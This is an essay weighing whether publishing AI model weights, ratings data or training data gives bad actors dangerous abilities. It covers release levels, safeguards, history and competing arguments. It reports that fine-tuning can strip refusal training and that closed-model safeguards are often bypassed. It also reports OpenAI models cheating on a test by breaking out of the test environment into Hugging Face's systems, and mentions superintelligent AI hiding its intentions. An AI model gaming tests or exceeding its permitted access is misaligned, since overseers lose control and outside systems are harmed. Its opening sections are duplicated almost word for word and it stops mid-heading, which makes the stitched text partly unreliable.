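# Does releasing AI model weights, ratings systems and training data give bad actors dangerous capabilities?

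## What is released when an AI model is opened?

An AI model is a program that learned its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Some developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access to their strongest models but keep them on computers they control. Others, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish models for anyone to download. Critics, including some of the companies that keep their models closed, object that this gives criminals, terrorists and hostile states abilities that a company running a closed model could refuse them. Whether the critics are right depends first on what is released. A developer who "opens" a model may publish its weights, its training data, the ratings that shaped its answers, or some mixture of these.

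### How developers make a model

Developers start with training data, which is the text, images, code or biological sequences from which a model learns. For a language model, the kind behind chatbots, this is a very large collection of documents from the web. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of text in 2019, and Meta's Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, says developers first filter out duplicates and harmful content, and sometimes examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Someone who has the data can search it to see what went into a model, and can train another model on it if they can afford the computing.

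The next stage is pre-training. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A language model learns to predict the next token in a text. When it predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve its next attempt, and the developer repeats this over trillions of tokens. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *Report* puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

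Training produces a file of numbers called weights. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them and takes up a little over five gigabytes; Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Anyone who has the file can run, copy, alter and share the model without repeating the training, which makes the weights by far the most valuable thing a developer can give away. The largest open models still need substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

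A person who has a model's weights has what the model learned, but not a readable record of the data it learned from. DeepSeek explains in a public account of how its models work that a model calculates each answer afresh and stores no copies of the original documents. Models do still sometimes reproduce passages from those documents word for word.

A network that has only been pre-trained, called a base model, mostly continues whatever text it receives. It does not reliably answer questions, let alone refuse them. Developers change this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. To make Llama 2 Chat, released in July 2023, Meta first trained the base model to imitate 27,540 example exchanges. Human raters then wrote prompts, chose the better of two answers to each, recorded how sure they were, and separately labelled the answers for safety. Meta used about 1.4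 million of these comparisons to train two more networks, one to score answers for helpfulness and the other for safety. Those scores guided the rest of the chat model's training.

Researchers call the comparisons "preference data" and the scoring network a "reward model". "Ratings system" is not a standard term; here it means both the ratings, whether from people or other AI models, and the reward model trained on them. Anyone with a ratings system can use it to train a different model to give the kinds of answers the raters preferred. Developers use each other's ratings in this way. Meta, for example, supplemented its own comparisons with seven smaller sets, two of them from Anthropic. But ratings mostly record which answers people prefer, and a weak model trained on them remains weak. For mathematics and code, developers often do without raters and reward any answer that a program can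 verify.

Fine-tuning also matters to the dispute because it costs a tiny fraction of what pre-training costs, and anyone with the weights can do it for any purpose.

### From internal use to full publication

Solaiman (2023) argued in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that "open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale, and set out six levels, from a model that nobody outside the company can access to one with everything published. Most of the examples below come from a similar scale in the *Report*. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.

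| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Vetted access | Selected organisations use the model | Mythos (Anthropic) |
| Hosted app | Anyone uses the model through a set interface | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API | Customers build the model into their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Customers also adjust the model, through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
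| Open weights | Anyone downloads, runs and alters the model | R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Anyone also studies the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, data and code, without use restrictions | The same, for any purpose | Apertus (a Swiss public consortium) |

Mythos is the exception, since Anthropic finished the product but withheld it from the public because of its cyberattack abilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites it as a case of a company's own safety policy blocking general release.

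Zhang draws the important line between the fifth and sixth rows. In the first five rows, the developer can update a filter, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or switch the model off, but from the sixth row on, it can do none of these things to a copy that someone else holds. A company can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Most models described as "open" come with their weights but not a full account of their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none gave the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the usual definition of open-source software. DeepSeek is typical. It publishes its weights and the code for running them under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but describes its training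 data only in general terms. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open models, likewise says that sharing data and training code is uncommon. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists several exceptions whose weights, data and code are all public, including Pythia and OLMo, and places Nvidia's Nemotron partway because much of its data is released but not all. Fully open models tend to be smaller and less capable. Apertus comes in versions of 8 and 70 billion weights, against Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, and its first version was well behind the leading models of its day. The debate over the strongest open models is therefore almost entirely about weights. How much publishing their data or ratings would add to the risk is a smaller and largely untested question.

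Licences vary too. The Llama licence forbids some uses, and Kimi K3's requires large commercial hosts to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Lambert says much of this has never been tested in court. Such terms may restrain a company that fears a lawsuit, but researchers with ties to the Chinese military built a military-intelligence tool on an early Llama model even though Meta's terms prohibited it.

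There are good reasons to publish weights. Outsiders can check a developer's claims against what the model does, and researchers who study a network's inner workings often need the weights, which an API does not expose. An organisation with sensitive records can process them on its own machines. Small developers can adapt a model to a language or trade that no large company serves, and Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Open weights also spread control of AI beyond a few firms and countries. More than twenty companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, urged American policymakers in July 2026 not to restrict open weights prematurely. The *Report* accepts that these benefits may outweigh the added risk, but only for models "not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues omit that condition when they cite the passage.

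### Safeguards in the model and around it

The *Report* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, in which OpenAI combines models with a chat window, web access and content checks. Developers put safeguards in both, and releasing the weights affects the two kinds of safeguard very differently.

Model-level safeguards come from fine-tuning. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, so the tendency to refuse is part of the weights. The host adds system-level safeguards around the model, such as filters that block harmful requests or answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and account bans. If someone asks a closed service for help breaking into a company's network, the model will probably refuse. If the person finds a wording that gets past the refusal, a filter may still catch the answer, and the host may ban the account after repeated attempts.

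The only safeguard left in a downloaded model is its training to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who holds the weights can train that away. The filters and monitoring stay on the developer's servers. A company that hosts an open model for customers can add its own filters, but somebody running a private copy for a criminal purpose has no reason to. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a risk policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026. In the policy, DeepSeek recognises that the guardrails on its own service are not included with the weights, and it requires every model intended for open release to be tested without them. The tests cover cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

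Safeguards on closed services can also fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that bypassing safeguards has become harder, but attempts still succeed at a high rate. A fair comparison is therefore between the imperfect safeguards of closed services and open-model safeguards that users can remove.

### Release decisions from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but declined to publish the full model, citing the risk that people would use its text maliciously. GPT-2 could write passable news prose, and OpenAI showed that a fine-tuned version could generate endless fake product reviews. The company released the model in stages, starting with the smaller of its four sizes. It released a version about half the full size in August and the complete model on 5 November, when it reported that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far".

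Critics had called OpenAI's caution overblown from the start. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do the harm OpenAI described. Outsiders also built a replica, OpenGPT-2, from OpenAI's published descriptions and a reconstruction of its training data, using about $50,000 in computing. It was available by August 2019, so withholding the full weights had delayed access to such a model by around six months. I would be wary of applying that to today's models, since few groups could afford to train a leading one.

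## What is released when an AI model is opened?

An AI model is a program that learned its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Some developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their strongest models on computers they control and sell access to them. Others, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish models for anyone to download. Critics, including some of the companies that keep their models closed, say this gives criminals, terrorists and hostile states abilities that the operator of a closed model could refuse them. Whether they are right depends first on what the developer releases. A developer who "opens" a model may publish its weights, its training data, the ratings that shaped its answers, or a combination of these.

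### How developers make a model

Developers start with training data, the text, images, code or biological sequences from which a model learns. For a language model, the kind behind chatbots, most of this is a very large collection of documents from the web. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text in 2019, and Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2024. Before training, developers filter out duplicates and harmful content, and sometimes examples that contain dangerous knowledge, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Someone who has the data can search it, see what went into a model, and train another model on it if they can afford the computing.

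The next stage is pre-training. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights. A language model's task is to predict the next token in a text. When it predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next attempt, and the developer repeats this over a vast number of examples. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

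Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called weights. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them and takes up a little over five gigabytes; Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Anyone with the file can run, copy, alter and share the model without repeating the training, so the weights are by far the most valuable thing a developer can release. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that the largest open models still need substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify. They expect most of the danger from those models to come from well-resourced groups.

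Someone who obtains a model's weights gets what the model learned, but not a readable copy of its training data. DeepSeek, in a public account of how its models work, explains that a model calculates each answer afresh and stores no copies of the original documents. Models do still sometimes reproduce passages word for word.

A network fresh from pre-training, called a base model, mostly continues whatever text it receives. It does not reliably answer or refuse questions. Developers change this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. For Llama 2 Chat, released in July 2023, Meta trained the model on 27,540 example prompts and responses. Human raters also wrote prompts, compared two answers to each, recorded how sure they were of their choice, and labelled the answers separately for safety. Meta used about 1.4 million of these comparisons to train two more networks,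 one to score answers for helpfulness and the other for safety. It then used those scores to train the chat model further.

Researchers call the comparisons "preference data" and the scoring network a "reward model". "Ratings system" is not a standard term; here it means both the ratings, whether from people or other AI models, and the reward model trained on them. Someone with a ratings system can use it to train a different model towards the answers the raters preferred. Developers already use each other's ratings. Meta, for example, supplemented its own with seven smaller sets, two of them from Anthropic. For mathematics and code, developers can do without raters and reward answers that a program verifies as correct.

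Fine-tuning also matters to the dispute because it costs far less than pre-training and anyone with the weights can do it for any purpose.

### From internal use to full publication

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Most of the examples below come from a similar scale in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another.

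| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Vetted access | Selected organisations use the model | Mythos (Anthropic) |
| Hosted app | People use the model through a set interface | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API | Customers build the model into their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Customers also adjust the model, through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
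| Open weights | Anyone downloads, runs and alters the model | R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Anyone also studies the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, data and code, without use restrictions | The same, for any purpose | Apertus (a Swiss public consortium) |

Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public because of the model's cyberattack abilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites Mythos as a case where dangerous capability led a company to rule out general release.

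Zhang considers the distinction between API access and open weights the most important one. With an API, the developer can update a filter, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or switch the model off. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of these things to a copy that someone else holds. A company can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

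Developers of most "open" models publish the weights but not the training data or training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of its training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software. DeepSeek is typical. It publishes its weights and the code for running them under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but describes its training data only in general terms. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open models, also says that developers do not commonly share data and training code.

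*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists several model families whose weights, data and code are all public, including Pythia and OLMo. It counts Nvidia's Nemotron as partway to fully open, since Nvidia releases much of the data but not all. Fully open models can be far smaller than the leading open-weight ones. Apertus, which is fully open, has versions with 8 and 70 billion weights, while the open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The first version of Apertus was also well behind the best models of its day. The debate over the strongest open models is therefore almost entirely about their weights, and what releasing their data or ratings would add is a separate question.

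Licences vary too. Llama's forbids some uses, and Kimi K3's requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement. Lambert says much of this has never come before a court. Such terms may restrain a company that fears a lawsuit, but they did not stop researchers with ties to the Chinese military from building a military-intelligence tool on an early Llama model without Meta's permission.

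There are good reasons to publish weights. Outsiders can check a developer's claims against what the model does, and researchers who study a network's inner workings often need the weights, which an API does not expose. An organisation can process sensitive records on its own machines. Small developers can adapt a model to a language or trade that no large company serves, and Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Open weights also spread control of a powerful technology beyond a few firms and countries. In July 2026, more than twenty companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, urged American policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that these benefits may outweigh the added risk, but only for models "not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues omit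 that condition when they cite the passage.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content processing. Developers put safeguards both in the models and in the system around them, and releasing the weights affects these two kinds of safeguards very differently.

Model-level safeguards come from fine-tuning. The developer trains the network to refuse harmful requests, so the tendency to refuse is part of the weights. System-level safeguards are measures the host runs around the model, such as filters that block harmful requests or answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and account bans. If someone asks a closed service for help breaking into a company's network, the model may refuse. If they find a way past the refusal, a filter may still block the answer, and the host may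 ban their account after repeated attempts.

The only safeguard left in a downloaded model is its training to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who holds the weights can train that away. The filters and monitoring stay on the developer's servers. A company that hosts an open model for customers can add its own filters, but someone running a private copy for a criminal purpose has no reason to. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a risk policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026. Because the guardrails on DeepSeek's own service are not included with the weights, the company will leave them out when testing every model it plans to release openly. The tests cover cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

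Safeguards on closed services can be bypassed too. This has become harder, but attackers still succeed at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A fair comparison of open and closed models should account for these failures as well as users' ability to remove an open model's safeguards.

### Release decisions from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but declined to publish the full model, citing the risk of malicious use. The worry was that people would misuse the text it generated. GPT-2 could write passable news prose, and OpenAI showed that a fine-tuned version could generate endless fake product reviews. The company instead released the model in stages. A version about half the full size came out in August, and the complete model followed on 5 November, when OpenAI reported that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far".

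Some researchers had called OpenAI's caution overblown from the start. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do the harm OpenAI described. By August 2019, outsiders had built a replica, OpenGPT-2, from OpenAI's published descriptions and a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, using about $50,000 of computing. Withholding the full weights had delayed them by around six months. That delay is a poor guide to how long it would take to replicate today's leading models, which very few groups could afford to train. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, private and sold access through an API.

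Meta partly opened its first LLaMA models, which it announced on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights to academics and other researchers who applied, case by case, under a non-commercial licence. A week later somebody put the files on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and a link appeared on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face and GitHub, the main sites for sharing models and code, and both complied, but copies were already spreading through online AI communities. Unlike vetting people who use a model on a company's servers, vetting people before sending them the weights works only as long as every one of them keeps the files private.

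Access to LLaMA's weights also let outside researchers build on the base model. A Stanford group fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA at modest cost into Alpaca, whose abilities were comparable to those of one of OpenAI's commercial GPT-3 models. By July 2023 Meta had stopped trying to limit access to researchers only and had released Llama 2 for general download, with many commercial uses allowed.

Since then the lead in open models has moved to China. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably on a number of tests to o1, a closed OpenAI model trained to reason step by step. New or improved models followed in 2025 and 2026 from Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.AI (GLM). In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. By December 2025 Stanford HAI judged that Chinese models, especially the open-weight ones, seemed to have caught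 up with or even passed models from elsewhere. In August 2026, by Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

The best closed models are still ahead of open-weight models. Their lead is usually measured by the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to reach a level a closed one has already reached. Estimates from late 2025 were as high as about a year, and Mozilla estimated roughly four months in September 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. These figures are based on different tests, so it is uncertain how much the lag has changed.

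Under DeepSeek's new policy, the requirements for releasing a model depend on how it compares with existing models. According to Liu, DeepSeek can release a model after ordinary safety tests if it is weaker than the best existing open-weight model in a given area of risk. A model that matches or beats the best open model needs further analysis and the approval of an ethics committee. If it also reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if testing shows a sufficient margin of safety. Each time any developer releases a stronger open model, more of DeepSeek's models fall into the least restricted tier.

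## What is the argument against open release, and who makes it?

Critics of open release disagree about which models developers should withhold and for how long, but most of them rely on the same six premises:

1. The model has a dangerous capability, such as finding flaws in software and writing exploits for them.
2. Some people want to use that capability to do harm.
3. Those people lack it now.
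4. Releasing the weights removes barriers that would otherwise stop them.
5. Nobody can undo the release.
6. The harm the release adds outweighs the benefits.

If all six hold for a model, for the same people and the same kind of harm, its developer should keep the weights private. A model that saves a government's hackers a week of work may be useless to someone who wants to make a poison, so we can't infer much about the poisoner from evidence about the hackers.

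### Facts and value judgements

The first five premises are empirical. Testers can roughly measure what a model can do, and criminal records are some evidence of how many people want to misuse it.

Whether attackers already have a capability depends on the date. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reports that, as of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were restricting access to the strongest hacking abilities, and open-weight models had not yet reached that level. Once an open model does, attackers will have the capability even if the next developer withholds its weights.

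The premise about barriers is weaker if attackers can easily get round a closed service's filters, because opening the same model then changes little. Some obstacles also remain after release, since running a large model still takes skill and expensive computers. But the developer can no longer choose who uses the model. The essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* concludes that nearly all the defences proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fail for open models because they assume that bad actors do not have the weights.

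Hardly anyone disputes that release is irreversible, and even the companies that campaign for open weights accept the point.

The last premise is partly a value judgement. The harm a release adds is a question of fact, and so is much of the benefit, but two people could agree on the facts and still disagree about the release. They might disagree, for example, about whether to accept a small added chance of a catastrophe so that people do not depend on a few companies for a technology they need. Some of the benefits are also hard to compare with the harms. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released*, another essay, weighs the harm from misuse against the help that open weights give to safety researchers outside the AI companies and to the public's understanding of what AI can do. Both benefits could make it less likely that people lose control of AI, but deciding how many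 extra crimes to accept in exchange is a value judgement.

### How to measure the added harm

Researchers call the harm that a release adds its marginal risk. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, proposed comparing open models with closed models or with older technology, and found little evidence of added risk either way. A few months later many of the same researchers turned the idea into a procedure. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divided the assessment into six steps, which are easiest to follow with an example such as scam emails written for a particular victim:

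1. Identify the threat. Who would send the emails, how, and with what resources? A lone fraudster and a government agency would work differently.
2. Establish the existing risk. How much of this fraud would there be without open models?
3. Establish the existing defences, such as spam filters and fraud laws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Do criminals with an open model succeed more often than they would with a closed model, or with none? Filters may stop an email whether a person or a model wrote it.
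5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. Filters can improve, and open models may help to improve them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will get better or cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had left steps incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough to show an added risk from open models, though they did not conclude that the studies were wrong. Researchers had often talked past each other because they examined different steps under different assumptions.

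They also tried the procedure on two threats themselves. Open models posed a considerable added risk of fake sexual images, because someone could fine-tune an image model to depict a particular person and then share the model with people who had no technical skill. The added risk from automated searches for software flaws was low. Free tools for finding flaws had existed for years, and the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model.

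That second finding dates from February 2024 and should not reassure anyone now. It depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. AI models have since become far better at hacking, so the assessment needs repeating.

The answer can depend on what open release is compared with. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people attempt the same kind of attack in a year. With no AI model, 1% succeed. With a closed model, 1.2% succeed because its safeguards sometimes fail. With an open model, 2% succeed.

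| What attackers would otherwise have | Successes without the release | Successes with it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| A closed model | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| An equally good open model | 20 | 20 | 0 |

All three results are correct, and a company can choose the one that suits it. The comparison with an equal open model can hide a gradual increase. If ten open models were released one after another, and each raised the success rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the rate would rise from 1% to 2%. Each developer could truthfully say that its release added one success, though together the releases added ten. DeepSeek's new policy partly guards against this by requiring further analysis of any model that matches or beats the best open one.

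If another developer would have released an equal open model four months later anyway, the release adds about three successes over the closed model, not eight. If the open model also tempts another 500 people to try, a 2% success rate across 1,500 attempts gives 30 successes, 18 more than with the closed model. These figures leave out attacks that defenders prevent with the same model, and they count every success equally, whether it is a stolen bank account or an epidemic.

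Even a complete assessment would not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot weigh the added risk against the benefits, or count what people lose when a developer withholds a model. It also leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Who makes the argument

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made an early and detailed version of this argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open release had done much more good than harm so far, and thought that the models of the day probably fell short of the most extreme dangers. But they worried that later models might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, or attack critical infrastructure. Because a release can't be undone, they wanted developers to assess the risks first, including what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the model.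 They thought some models would be too dangerous to open "at least initially", but might become safe to release as society's defences improved. Meanwhile, developers could release models in stages, or give researchers and auditors special access.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared open release of big models to "being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics chain. *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reports the Toronto speech in which he made the comparison. He said bad actors could then fine-tune the models for all sorts of purposes, and he urged regulators to concentrate on closing them off. Much of what the comparison implies is in dispute. A working bomb can destroy a city, but someone who downloads a model still needs a target, and may need materials and skill that the model cannot supply.

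Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has more sympathy for openness. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that open weights speed up safety research, including his own group's, and help to share power. But he also said that once open models have dangerous capabilities, it is impossible to keep bad actors from using them. When Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026, he warned that open models could be even more dangerous, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026). He also objected to a private company deciding alone who could use Mythos to protect their systems. He proposed a public regulator, like the one that approves medicines in the United States, and an international agreement that included China.

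The dispute became much more urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote that K3 worried him because most AI safety policy assumes a small number of companies that can control how people use their models. He said publishing the weights of a model as strong as K3 would "completely change this", although he also expected many benefits. Meanwhile, American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

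Amodei opposed such a ban in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but wrote that other open models were potentially riskier than closed ones, because developers struggle to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not help, since a legitimate business is unlikely to carry out an attack. Amodei wanted mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether the model behaves as its developers intend. He said those tests should show whether open models are in fact more dangerous.

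He ranked misuse second, behind the danger that an authoritarian government would build the world's most powerful AI and use it to dominate other countries or repress its own people. That danger hardly depends on whether anyone publishes the weights, because the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret. He therefore also called for tighter controls on chip sales to China and for action against large-scale distillation of American models.

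Amodei did not say what should happen to an open model that fails its tests. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed this out in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. The industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, he wrote, so defending only models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" may soon exclude the strongest ones. If a failed test blocks release, the policy would in practice ban some open models. The American government appeared to be moving in a similar direction. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* reported in August that the White House planned to extend its framework for advanced AI to open models once their hacking abilities matched those of Mythos.

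OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a more specific warning in mid-August. The month before, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a test had broken out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman wrote that the incident showed what ordinary attackers would soon be able to do. OpenAI had limited its strongest hacking tools to trusted defenders, but other companies had since released open models only a few months behind. He wrote that the next open model, due at the end of August, seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His post did not name the model but linked to Z.AI's GLM-5.3, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*.

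Brockman did not ask anyone to stop the release, and he thought AI might eventually give defenders the advantage. He advised companies to start using AI for their own security immediately. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI had itself planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 are one way to check whether Brockman's alarm was justified.

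### The case for releasing anyway

The best-known reply is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. More than 270 organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and Google. Most of it makes the economic case for open models, including lower costs for routine work and less dependence on one supplier.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of the weights, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But the signatories argue that closed models are not safe by default either, since attackers can breach or misuse them and outsiders may be unable to see what has gone wrong. They add that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure, that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that more people can find and fix an open model's weaknesses. Amodei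 doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

The letter contains no test results or figures on misuse to support these claims. It makes a stronger case against banning open models in general than for releasing any particular one, because it does not address what a developer should do with a model that would clearly help someone cause mass deaths. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", which leaves room for some limits.

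Amodei and the signatories both oppose a general ban, but they want different evidence before anyone restricts a model. Amodei wants tests before release. The signatories also favour testing, but they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and do not propose a test that every model must pass. If "demonstrated" means that somebody has already been hurt, there will be no such evidence until after the weights are public.

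Nathan Lambert, whose company Interconnects AI signed the letter, had argued a few months earlier that critics were repeating old mistakes. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he recalled that people had called open models extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and that both scares had passed. He also pointed out that far fewer groups could run an open equivalent of Mythos than could download it, though he accepted that many still could. He guessed that such a model would need about 100 high-end chips, costing roughly $10,000 a day. He wrote that the best attackers would get better tools, but that releasing the model "won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

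Two false alarms are a reason to ask for good evidence, but the next alarm could still be real, as Lambert accepted. He found the danger to computer systems far more tangible than the earlier fears, and thought it might make releasing models above some level of ability "morally grey". By his cost estimate, the teenager could not afford an attack, but an organised criminal gang could pay $10,000 a day for as long as the attack was profitable. He also valued the 6 to 18 months that open models take to catch up with closed ones, because the delay gives people time to prepare. But Raschka calculated in December that the closest open model was only 93 days behind.

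Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database, answered Amodei on his blog, antirez. He believes that AI could cause human extinction, but considers open models the mildest of the risks. He wrote that the first serious accident will probably happen inside a leading laboratory while its staff are testing something new. One employee could also leak a closed model, whose weights would fill only a few terabytes. Open models come out after testing and after the public has used similar models through an API for some time. He wanted an international safety body recognized by governments, because he thought no single company should decide whether its own model is safe enough.

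Release isn't safe just because leaks may well be more dangerous. A leak is harmful because it gives the weights to people who should not have them, and publication does the same. Sanfilippo's argument works only if open models are weaker or better tested than the ones a laboratory might leak. They have usually been weaker, but developers mostly decide for themselves how thoroughly to test them.

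Alexander's reply is unusual because he agrees with the critics about much of the danger. He expects criminals to use open models for hacking, and would be shocked if the world avoided even a small disaster. He is still neutral on open weights and would wait, because he argues that governments rarely act on warnings but react strongly once something has gone wrong. He therefore thinks campaigners should use their influence to prevent a danger only when the first small disaster would come too late for governments to respond. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a danger, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.

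Alexander thinks hacking is different because it would cost billions of dollars, and governments would then ban open models. He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the incidents he looked at was zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an attack that kills two people instead of one should lead to a ban before anyone can kill thousands. The best objection, which he raises himself, is that these attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be none between the time AI makes them slightly more deadly and the time it makes them far more deadly. He agrees that this is a risk, but expects attacks to become more common as they become easier, and thinks hacking alone would get the public's attention.

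A ban also cannot recall weights that people already have. Waiting for a small disaster before banning releases works only if no model released by then can cause a large one, and nobody can later improve one until it can. Waiting seems reasonable for hacking, where attacks are frequent and companies can often repair the damage, but it is much riskier for biological weapons. A low median death toll is also weak evidence of safety, because the concern is a single attack that kills far more people than all the others.

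### Does the argument protect closed companies?

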